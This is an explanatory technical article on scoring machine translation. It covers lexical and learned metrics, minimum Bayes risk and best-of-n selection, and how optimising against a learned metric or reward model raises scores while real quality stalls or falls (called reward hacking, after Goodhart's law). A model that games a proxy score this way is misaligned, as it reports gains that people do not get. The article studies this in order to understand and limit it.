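# Over-optimising a learned metric in machine translation: repeated minimum Bayes risk selection, drift from human judgement, and stopping rules

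## How translation quality is scored, by people and by metrics

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Current systems are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next word, so one system can produce dozens of different translations of the same sentence. Developers take advantage of this. They sample many candidates, score each one with an automatic quality metric and keep the candidate with the best score. Some then train the system on the translations they kept, and go round again. Up to a point the translations get better. Past that point the metric's score goes on rising while the translations stop improving or get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. (Papers also call it metric bias, metric overfitting, metric interference or reward hacking.)

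Most of these metrics are neural networks that predict the scores human raters would give. Whether a rising score reflects better translation depends on what the metric computes and how closely its scores match the raters' scores.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores still in common use compare the system's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday", and a system produces "They have put the meeting off to Friday". For each run length from one to four words, the metric BLEU calculates the fraction of runs in the output that also occur in the reference. It combines the four fractions in a geometric mean and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Here three of the eight single words match (the, meeting, Friday), one of the seven two-word runs matches (the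 meeting), and none of the longer runs do. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so standard software applies smoothing, which raises the score here to only about 12 out of 100.

The four fractions for the output "The meeting was postponed until Monday" are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a BLEU score of 76. This translation would make somebody miss the meeting, but it scores six times as high as the correct one.

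BLEU's inventors designed it to score whole test sets, where accidents like this partly cancel out, so it works better at that scale than the example suggests. Another lexical metric, chrF, counts shared sequences of up to six characters instead of words. It gives partial credit for "postponing" when the reference has "postponed", but almost none for "put off". BERTScore and YiSi-1 allow looser matches by comparing vectors that a pretrained language model computes for each word, so "put off" can count as close to "postponed". Neither is trained on human judgements of translations.

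### Training a network on human ratings

A learned metric does involve such training. Its builders start from a multilingual encoder, a network pretrained on raw text in many languages that turns a sentence into a vector. They add a small output layer that produces one number. Then they train the network on translations that people have already rated, adjusting it until its number lands as close as possible to the rating. In symbols, the metric is a function

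$$\hat{q} = M(x, h, r)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $h$ the translation, $r$ the reference and $\hat{q}$ the predicted rating.

COMET-22 is a typical learned metric. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, its encoder is XLM-RoBERTa large. It is trained mostly on direct assessments, in which a rater gives a translation one overall score without marking errors. These ratings come from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks supply most of the field's human ratings. Because the scores come without explanations, training strengthens the metric's response to any feature of the text that tends to accompany high ratings, whether or not it has much to do with quality.

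COMET-22 needs a reference translation, which usually isn't available outside a test set. Quality estimation (QE) metrics need only the source and the translation. CometKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET-22, and its builders trained it on the same ratings. To choose among candidate translations of a new sentence, developers can rank them with a QE metric, or they can use a reference-based metric with the system's other samples as references, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection.

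Most of the literature uses a few families of learned metric. COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET originated at the translation company Unbabel and share a code base. xCOMET also marks the errors it detects and comes in much larger sizes, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters. Google develops MetricX. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built the 2025 version by fine-tuning the open-weights language model Gemma 3 on public WMT ratings (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). MetricX predicts an error penalty between 0 and 25, so lower scores are better, the reverse of COMET. BLEURT, also from Google, encodes the translation together with the reference and ignores the source. UniTE and xCOMET can each score a translation using the source, the reference or both.

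The learned metrics are less independent than their different names suggest. Developers built most of them from similar encoders and used overlapping collections of WMT ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores on individual translations. Some of this correlation is expected, since two metrics that both track quality should agree. Some probably comes from shared error, but the coefficient alone can't show how much.

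Lately many researchers have prompted a general-purpose language model to judge translations instead of training a metric. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate each segment without listing errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted a smaller model three times, for accuracy, fluency and consistency, and added up the errors it returned. Scoring the 2026 test set took Garland and Berger 68 million input tokens. That is affordable for one evaluation but much less so for scoring dozens of candidates for every sentence of a training corpus, which may be part of why the small trained metrics are still used for selection.

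### What the raters do

The most detailed of the common rating methods is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. A rater reads the source and the translation, marks each stretch of text that contains an error, and gives the error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The score follows by arithmetic. WMT counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor slip of punctuation, with a flat 25 for a segment left untranslated. Some researchers, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, among them, also cap the total at 25:

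$$\text{penalty} = \min(5 \times \text{major} + 1 \times \text{minor},\ 25)$$

WMT writes the total with a minus sign, so higher is better. Many papers report the penalty without the sign, so lower is better. In the meeting example, "Monday" for "Friday" would presumably count as one major error and lose 5 points, while the paraphrase would lose none. BLEU instead scored the paraphrase below the translation with the wrong day.

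MQM is slow, and WMT now uses error span annotation (ESA) for most languages. Raters mark errors and their severity, but not their category, and then give a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. In the guidelines, 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". WMT (2026) has since adopted a contrastive version in which raters see three systems' translations at once.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a metric by using it to score translations that people have also rated, then comparing the two sets of scores at two levels.

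At the level of systems, the question is whether the metric ranks whole translation systems as people do. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy: take every pair of systems, average each system's scores over the test set, and count how often the metric and the raters name the same winner. WMT now uses a refinement, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also takes account of how clear the win is. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the p-value from a test of whether $i$ beats $j$. SPA is the average over all pairs of

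$$1 - |p_{ij}^{\text{human}} - p_{ij}^{\text{metric}}|$$

If the human ratings give 0.02 (a near-certain win) and the metric's scores give 0.45 (close to chance), the pair contributes 0.57. Under plain accuracy, it would contribute 1.

At the level of single segments (sentences in older data, whole paragraphs in 2025), evaluators compare pairs of translations of the same source text. WMT's measure, written acc*eq, is the share of these pairs that the metric orders as the raters did. Raters often give two translations the same score, but a network that outputs long decimals almost never does, so the evaluators first pick a threshold below which a difference in the metric's scores counts as a tie. In IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a contest for metrics of spoken-language translation, the organisers use a related statistic, Kendall's tau. They describe it as measuring the ability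 to select the best translation of a given source, which anyone using a metric to choose among candidates relies on.

Metrics generally agree with human raters more closely on systems than on segments, because averaging over a test set cancels random errors, though not systematic ones such as a preference for a certain style that the metric has learned from past raters.

### Where agreement stands

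The 2026 task closed in August, but Kim and colleagues and Garland and Berger both wrote up their entries without the official human results, so the latest full figures are from the 2025 findings. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters with human ratings. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs that had references. SENTINEL-CAND and SENTINEL-SRC are trained networks that serve as controls. SENTINEL-CAND takes only the translation as input and SENTINEL-SRC takes only the source, so both lack information needed to judge a translation.

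| Metric | Type | Uses a reference | Systems (SPA) | Segments (acc*eq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | lexical | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | lexical | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | learned | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | learned | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | learned, QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
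| SENTINEL-CAND | control | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | learned, QE | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | control | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

BLEU, despite its faults, beats COMET-22 at both levels here, although trained metrics did well in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues consider the result surprising and not yet explained, but they suggest several possible causes. The organisers had deliberately chosen source texts that are hard to translate, the segments were long, there were fewer of them per language, and the languages were more varied than before. Replacing SPA with plain pairwise accuracy barely changed the results. One unusual year is too little evidence to conclude that counting words works better than training on ratings.

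CometKiwi's results are harder to dismiss, and they are poor for a metric meant to check a translation against its source. It ranked systems only slightly better than SENTINEL-SRC, which cannot distinguish between translations of the same text, and it did worse at both levels than SENTINEL-CAND, which has no access to the source text. A network can evidently predict human ratings fairly well from the translation alone.

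Metrics also missed many outright failures. For some languages, systems had written in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues used the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, to measure how well each metric identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF.

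The same study roughly estimates how large a gap in metric scores must be before human ratings are likely to differ significantly. For each pair of systems, the researchers recorded the gap and whether the human ratings differed significantly, then fitted a curve to predict significance from the gap. An 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings corresponds to a gap of about 3.0 points of BLEU, 2.8 of chrF, 0.017 of COMET-22 or 0.048 of CometKiwi. Papers often multiply COMET scores by 100, which turns 0.017 into 1.7 points.

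All such figures assume that the translations were produced independently of the metric. In the usual test, a system produces its output $h(x)$ before anyone computes $M(x, h(x), r)$. When developers use a metric $M'$ to choose the output, the output depends on that metric, and Pombal and colleagues write it as $h(x; M')$. $M'$ can be $M$ itself or a related metric. The 2025 data were not entirely free of this dependence. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed.

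COMET-22's segment-level figure of 0.539 measures how often it ranks two translations in the same order as human raters. The two translations usually come from different systems, most of which never used COMET. A developer who samples a hundred translations from one system and keeps the highest-scoring one needs to know how good that translation is, but very few of the translations rated for the 0.539 figure were selected this way.

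## How one round of minimum Bayes risk selection works

A translation model assigns a probability to every output, and for years most systems tried to find the most probable one. They used beam search, which builds a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. Developers turned to selecting translations by a metric instead because the most probable translation is often not the best.

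### The trouble with the most probable translation

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen", which means that anyone could have seen the outbreak coming. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which is literal and makes little sense. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". The model's log-probability was −2.82 for the literal version and −18.1 for the human one, which makes the literal version about four million times as probable under the model. Unlike the human translation, the literal version uses common words in the expected order.

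Translation models also spread probability very thinly across possible translations. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from their models. Between English and German, the distinct translations among those 1,000 covered only 7 to 9% of the total probability on average. For 47% of the English sentences, all 1,000 German samples were different. Because so many translations are nearly equal in probability, Eikema and Aziz call the most probable one "essentially arbitrary".

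Stahlberg and Byrne, cited by Eikema and Aziz, found that the most probable output is often the empty string. A plausible reason is that the probability of a full translation is split among thousands of possible wordings, while there is only one way to write nothing. Beam search therefore works as well as it does partly because it fails to find the most probable output, and wider beams, which search more thoroughly, tend to give worse translations.

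### From expected utility to an average over samples

Even when no two samples are identical, most of them have a lot in common, and MBR selection makes use of this. Suppose we could ask every competent translator for a version of the source sentence $x$. A good candidate $h$ would score well, on average, against all of those versions:

$$h^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,u(h, r)\,]$$

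Here $u(h, r)$ is the utility metric's score for $h$ with $r$ as the reference. The term "minimum Bayes risk" comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising risk.

Nobody knows the distribution $P_{\text{human}}$, so the method puts the translation model's own distribution in its place. Nobody can sum over every possible sentence either, so it takes a random sample and averages, which is a Monte Carlo estimate. With a set of candidates $H$ and a set of sampled translations $R$, the rule becomes

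$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(h, r)$$

The members of $R$ are pseudo-references, machine translations that stand in for human references. In most experiments $H$ and $R$ are the same set.

Minimum Bayes risk selection predates neural translation. Kumar and Byrne adapted it from speech recognition in their 2004 paper, *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. They took the 1,000 most probable outputs of a Chinese–English system, weighted each by its probability, and picked the one with the lowest expected loss. They aimed to tune a system's output to whichever metric the user cared about, and their losses included BLEU, word error rate and a comparison of parse trees.

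Eikema and Aziz replaced the list of top outputs with random samples. More probable translations appear more often in the samples, so the weights are no longer necessary. They used 30 samples and METEOR, a metric that mainly matches words. When the results were also scored with METEOR, MBR scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3, averaged over directions into and out of English) but lower for German (34.4 against 37.1).

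Freitag and colleagues were the first to use a learned metric as the utility. They used BLEURT with 1,000 samples per sentence, and professional raters found fewer errors in the resulting English–German translations than in beam search output. The BLEURT score rose from 71.6 to 79.0, above the 75.6 of a second human translation, while BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4.

### A worked example

Suppose a model samples three translations of a sentence, A, B and C, and each serves both as a candidate and as a pseudo-reference. The metric fills in a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference:

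| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

MBR selects B because it is reasonably close to both A and C, which are far apart. The 1.00s on the diagonal come from comparing each candidate with itself. They add the same amount to every mean, so they don't affect the ranking.

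If the model had produced C twice, the last column would count double, the means would become 0.75, 0.825 and about 0.84, and C would win. Repeated samples act as extra votes, which is how the model's probabilities enter the calculation. If the metric gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, only the number of votes would matter, and with enough samples MBR would return the most probable translation. Kumar and Byrne observe that ordinary decoding amounts to MBR with this kind of loss, which treats a good paraphrase as no better than nonsense.

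They call the selected output a "consensus translation". The consensus is only among the model's own samples, and the chosen candidate has the highest average score against them. Those samples can share a mistake. If the source has a meeting postponed until Friday but sixty of a hundred samples have "Monday", a translation with "Monday" will probably be selected because it resembles most of the pseudo-references.

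A metric that takes the source as input has some chance of correcting this. COMET-22 turns the source, candidate and reference into three separate vectors, then computes a score from all three (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024, *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*). BLEURT does not use the source, so when BLEURT is the utility, the source sentence affects the choice only through the samples that the model generated from it.

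To test how well pseudo-references replace human ones, Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 candidates by their BLEURT score against a human reference. The candidate that MBR had selected without access to that reference had a median rank of 8, while the beam search output had a median rank of 181. The candidate that scored best against a second human translation had a median rank of 18. The average score against many machine translations therefore predicted the reference-based score better than the score against one more human translation did. This is good evidence that MBR finds candidates to which BLEURT gives high scores. Those candidates may still not be good translations, which the researchers list as a possible pitfall of the method.

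### QE reranking

QE reranking drops the pseudo-references altogether and keeps the candidate with the highest QE score:

$$h^{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \mathrm{QE}(x, h)$$

In principle this could detect the wrong day even if every sample contained it. But each candidate's score depends on that candidate alone, so nothing offsets a mistakenly high score. Under MBR, a strange candidate has to score well against many ordinary ones, which is difficult.

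Freitag and colleagues saw the effect when they reranked their 1,000 samples with two COMET QE metrics from 2020 and 2021. Some of the selected translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source, and raters scored the output lower than beam search output. However, the samples were unfiltered, so the pool included many poor translations. Later experiments usually sample more carefully.

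### What selection costs

With $N$ candidates that double as pseudo-references, MBR requires $N^2$ metric scores per sentence, while QE reranking requires $N$. For 1,000 candidates, that is a million scores against a thousand. Both methods also require generating the candidates, which takes computation proportional to $N$.

$H$ and $R$ can differ in size. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared 405 candidates scored against one another (164,025 scores) with 1,005 candidates scored against only 100 pseudo-references (100,500 scores). The second arrangement gave better results on the utility metric, even though it needed fewer scores. They also tried a two-stage version, in which they used a crude word-matching score to cut the pool to 50 candidates and then the real utility metric to select from those.

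The quality of the candidates matters more than the quality of the pseudo-references, so it makes sense to save compute on the pseudo-references. Freitag and colleagues tested this by combining candidates and pseudo-references from a large and a small translation model. Large-model candidates with small-model pseudo-references reached a BLEURT score of 76.2, and the reverse combination reached 73.0. When the small model supplied both, MBR scored only 0.8 points higher than that model's own beam search, and raters preferred the beam search output.

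Vamvas and Sennrich avoided quadratic scoring time in another way. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so they averaged the vectors of all 1,024 pseudo-references into one and scored each candidate once against the average. Scoring time fell from 23.1 seconds per segment to 1.1, and total time, including generation, from 27.9 to 5.9, compared with 0.2 for beam search. On BLEURT, which was not used for selection, beam search averaged 73.17, full MBR 74.93 and MBR with the averaged vector 74.67. Averaging doesn't work when BLEURT is the utility, because BLEURT encodes candidate and reference together, so there is no separate reference vector to average.

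These time savings matter for anyone who wants to train on the selected translations. At the speeds above, a corpus of 100,000 segments would take about 32 days on one graphics card with full MBR and about 7 days with averaging.

### Sampling methods

The candidates depend on how the developer samples them. At each step the model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, trained systems with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In one of their examples, all but five tokens had a probability below 0.02, but those unlikely tokens together made up 21% of the total probability. Ancestral sampling draws from the full distribution, so it would pick an unlikely token at that position about one time in five. A long sentence has many positions where such a pick could introduce an error.

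The other methods cut off unlikely tokens by different rules. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, whether the model's distribution is sharp or flat. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, which can still be large (almost 400 tokens in one case with $p = 0.9$). Epsilon sampling discards every token whose probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$. Any of these can be combined with a temperature $\tau$. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, which makes the samples more varied.

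The researchers compared the methods with 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility. For English to German they got these scores:

| Method | BLEURT (the utility) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no MBR | 74.4 | 37.1 |
| MBR, epsilon ($\epsilon = 0.02$, $\tau = 1$) | 78.6 | 34.7 |
| MBR, ancestral ($\tau = 1$) | 78.9 | 33.3 |
| MBR, nucleus ($p = 0.9$, $\tau = 1.5$) | 78.9 | 31.9 |
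| MBR, top-k ($k = 10$, $\tau = 1$) | 79.0 | 33.5 |
| MBR, epsilon ($\epsilon = 0.02$, $\tau = 2$) | 79.6 | 27.5 |

A developer going by BLEURT would choose epsilon sampling at the higher temperature, which scored highest, but professional raters found more errors in it than in any other MBR setting. They found the fewest errors in the MBR setting with the lowest BLEURT score. They still preferred every MBR setting to beam search.

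One German sentence in the test set is about a security service enforcing a curfew. With nucleus sampling, MBR selected "A security guard keeps watch over the premises", and the raters marked "premises" as a major error. Comparing the samples with each other did not eliminate this translation, but epsilon sampling would have excluded it, because the model had given "premises" a probability below 0.02.

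This advice is in some tension with the theory. The average over $R$ is an unbiased estimate of expected utility under the model only if the pseudo-references come from ancestral sampling, and Eikema and Aziz showed that nucleus samples and beam search lists distort it. They recommend ancestral samples for $R$ and whatever yields the best pool for $H$. In their experiments, nucleus sampling and beam search produced a higher share of good candidates than ancestral sampling, and pooling all three worked best overall. Vamvas and Sennrich used one epsilon-sampled set for both $H$ and $R$. They accept that the estimate may be biased because the approach has worked well in practice.

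### Returns to more candidates

A larger pool of samples seems to help, unlike a wider beam. Eikema and Aziz increased the pool from 30 candidates to 405, using BEER, a trained but non-neural metric, as the utility. They found that BEER and BLEU rose at similar rates and concluded that the output was not overfitting the utility. That conclusion may not hold for neural metrics, given how far BLEU fell when BLEURT was the utility. In the 2021 experiments with BLEURT, Freitag and colleagues found that eight random candidates were enough to beat beam search's BLEURT score on the English–German test set, and that the score was still rising at 1,000 candidates.

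Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *When is more search useful?* They used four models to translate 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German, generating 1,024 candidates for each sentence by epsilon sampling. They then drew smaller subsets from each pool 20 times and ran the selection on every subset. This gave a curve for each sentence showing how the selected translation's score grows with the number of candidates. They defined a sentence's total gain as the difference in score between one candidate and 1,024, then looked for the number of candidates at which it reached 95% of that gain.

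For TowerPlus-2B, a model specialised in translation, about 60% of sentences had stopped improving by 128 candidates. The rest kept improving with larger pools. Under MBR, the sentences with most left to gain tended to be those whose candidates differed most in meaning, as measured by COMET-22. A developer could use such signals to decide when to stop sampling early.

The later gains are small. Going from 8 candidates to 256 typically added between 0.01 and 0.04 to the average COMET-22 score, but required 32 times as many samples and, for full MBR, 1,024 times as many metric scores. For comparison, Lavie and colleagues linked a gap of 0.017 to a likely difference in human ratings, but most of the output they studied had not been selected with the metric.

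The main MBR experiments used COMET-22 both to select translations and to evaluate them. Evaluation used human references instead of the pseudo-references used in selection, but the network was the same. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a study of the selection objective. The 60% figure therefore marks when COMET-22 stops rising, and translation quality could level off sooner. Their QE reranking used CometKiwi to select and COMET-22 to evaluate, which is a weaker form of the same problem because both metrics were trained on the same ratings.

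### What theory guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derived a limit on how far MBR can fall short. They define regret as the expected utility of the best possible translation minus that of the selected one, both measured against human references. With $n$ samples, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

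$$\text{Regret}_n \;\le\; 2W \;+\; \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the model's distribution of translations and that of human translators, and more sampling does not reduce it. The other two terms shrink as $n$ grows. The last term dominates the second for large $n$, and halving it takes four times as many samples, which is consistent with the diminishing returns seen in experiments.

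The proof assumes that the utility is an inner product. This means the metric turns each of the two sentences into a vector of $d$ numbers, multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. BERTScore is close enough to this form for the proof to apply. Ichihara and colleagues note that COMET and MetricX are not, so the guarantee doesn't cover the learned metrics that developers most often use for selection. The upper limit on regret is also loose. With vectors of 1,024 numbers and 1,024 samples, its second term alone is about 3, although regret can't exceed 1 because the utility runs from 0 to 1. The result is therefore more informative about the rate of improvement than about the size of the regret at any realistic number of samples.

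Ichihara and colleagues also show that when the metric only approximates the true utility, the limit gains a term proportional to the metric's largest error on the sampled translations. This term does not shrink as the number of samples grows.

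## Why choosing by a metric exaggerates the metric's errors

A metric's errors can average out to zero over a pool of candidates and still distort the choice between them. Candidates that the metric overrates win more often than those it underrates, so the winners' scores are too high on average. The share of a winner's high score that reflects real quality depends on how widely quality and error vary within the pool.

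### Splitting the score into quality and error

Suppose a candidate's metric score is its real quality plus an error:

$$M = Q + E$$

$Q$ could be the average rating from a very large number of careful raters. Suppose also that, across the candidates for one sentence, $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, and that the error $E$ averages zero. Independence means the metric is as likely to overrate a bad translation as a good one.

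A developer draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. (QE reranking is best-of-n with a QE metric.) Let $e(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.42 for 8 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000, and by a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n, it never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Compared with a random candidate, the winner's expected score is higher by

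$$\text{score gain} = e(n)\,\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Only part of this is quality:

$$\text{quality gain} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2} \times \text{score gain}$$

The rest is error in the winner's favour. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same fraction and interpret it as selection effort divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

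The table shows this calculation for two pools of candidates. The error has a standard deviation of 1 in both, but quality varies half as much in one pool as in the other.

| Candidates | Score gain, quality spread 1 | Quality gain, quality spread 1 | Score gain, quality spread 0.5 | Quality gain, quality spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
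| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 0.72 |

With 50 candidates, halving the spread in quality lowers the score gain by about a fifth and the quality gain by more than two thirds. The quality gain falls so much because the candidates differ less in quality, and quality also accounts for a smaller share of the variance in scores (20% instead of 50%). A developer who sees only the score would notice a slightly smaller improvement.

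Later rounds of training may resemble the pool with the smaller quality spread. Fine-tuning on selected translations should teach the model to avoid its worst outputs, so the next round's candidates would differ less in quality. Differences in style that change the metric's score but not the raters' judgements could remain. This is a prediction from a simple model, not a measurement. Training might also narrow the spread of the metric's errors, and if both spreads halved, the real share would stay at one half.

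Selection also leaves the metric less able to rank the candidates that remain. In the pool with both spreads at 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 overall but only about 0.32 among the top 2% by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal errors this correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. A metric's agreement with raters on ordinary system output therefore overstates how well it can choose among the highest-scoring few of a thousand samples.

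Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that sentences gained more from a large pool of candidates when the translation model was less certain about its next token, as one would expect if uncertainty makes the candidates more varied. For TowerPlus-2B, the correlation between uncertainty and gain was 0.69 when COMET-22 both selected and evaluated, but 0.43 when CometKiwi selected and COMET-22 evaluated. Part of the extra gain in the first setting may be COMET-22's own error. But the second setting also used QE reranking instead of MBR, so the change of metric may not explain the whole difference.

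### When real quality falls

In this model, drawing more candidates never lowers quality, because the quality gain is a fixed share of the score gain, which grows with the number of candidates. The model therefore explains why a score overstates an improvement, but not why translations can get worse.

Independence alone sets a floor, even without normal distributions. If a candidate's quality goes up while its error stays the same, its chance of winning can only go up. So when errors are independent of quality, the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate. (This is a low bar, since a random sample is often worse than beam search output.)

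Quality can still rise and then sink back towards that floor if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score then usually comes from one very large error, and the translation could be of any quality, whereas with normal errors it usually comes from a good translation with a fairly lucky error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As selection tightened, expected quality rose, then dropped sharply to the average of the unselected pool. With exponential errors, which have thinner tails, it levelled off instead.

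Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for selection above a score threshold. They also examined two reward models, the networks that serve as the metric when developers train chatbots on human preferences. One model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked approximately normal, which makes heavy-tailed errors less likely, although the researchers measured scores, not errors. Translation metrics may have even less room for extreme errors, since some, such as MetricX, have a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues add that independence "seems to be violated in practice", which is probably the more important problem for translation.

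If the metric rewards something that harms quality, the errors tend to be high where quality is low. Let $c$ be the covariance of quality and error, which is negative in this case. The quality gain becomes

$$e(n)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2 + 2c}}$$

and it is negative whenever $c$ is below $-\sigma_Q^2$. Take 50 candidates and a correlation of −0.6 between quality and error. With both spreads at 1, the score rises by 2.01 and quality by 1.01. With the quality spread halved, the score still rises by 1.81, but quality falls by 0.14. The same faulty metric can therefore help while candidates differ a lot in quality and do harm once they don't. Again, these numbers are only an illustration.

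Quality can also rise and then fall within a single pool as $n$ grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and those of the wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation. In a small sample the best score usually belongs to a correct answer. In a large one it usually belongs to a wrong answer, because the wider distribution reaches further up. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

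$$n^* = e^{\,g^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two means and $s$ is the difference between the two standard deviations. If $g$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.4, this is about 23 candidates. If $s$ is 0.3, it is about 260. A developer would have to know the spreads very accurately to calculate a safe pool size from this formula.

Some errors in the metric do more harm than others. If the metric underrates one good translation, another good one may still win, but a bad translation that gets the top score always wins. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies another harm in reinforcement learning, where a model learns directly from the scores. A bad output whose score is too low to win can still slow training if the score is middling, because the model keeps producing outputs like it for a while.

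### Goodhart's law and the best-of-n curves

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the model with independent normal errors.
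- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. A metric trained on ordinary system output may misjudge the odd translations that turn up among a thousand random samples.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated for some reason that breaks down when somebody intervenes. Raters may give polished translations high scores because good systems produce polished text, but training a system to sound polished need not make it accurate.
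- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

Gao and colleagues used this classification to interpret the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

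The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the outputs from the model's usual ones. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

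In the model with independent normal errors, $e(n)$ is almost exactly proportional to $d$, so quality would follow a straight line, which matches the $\alpha$ term. Gao and colleagues point out that such errors can't make quality fall, and they attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal effects. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent downwards less. A larger chatbot gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$.

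The experiment is from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a newer version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 candidates. They wanted to know how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, which also involves selection among normal draws, the gain in real quality is at most

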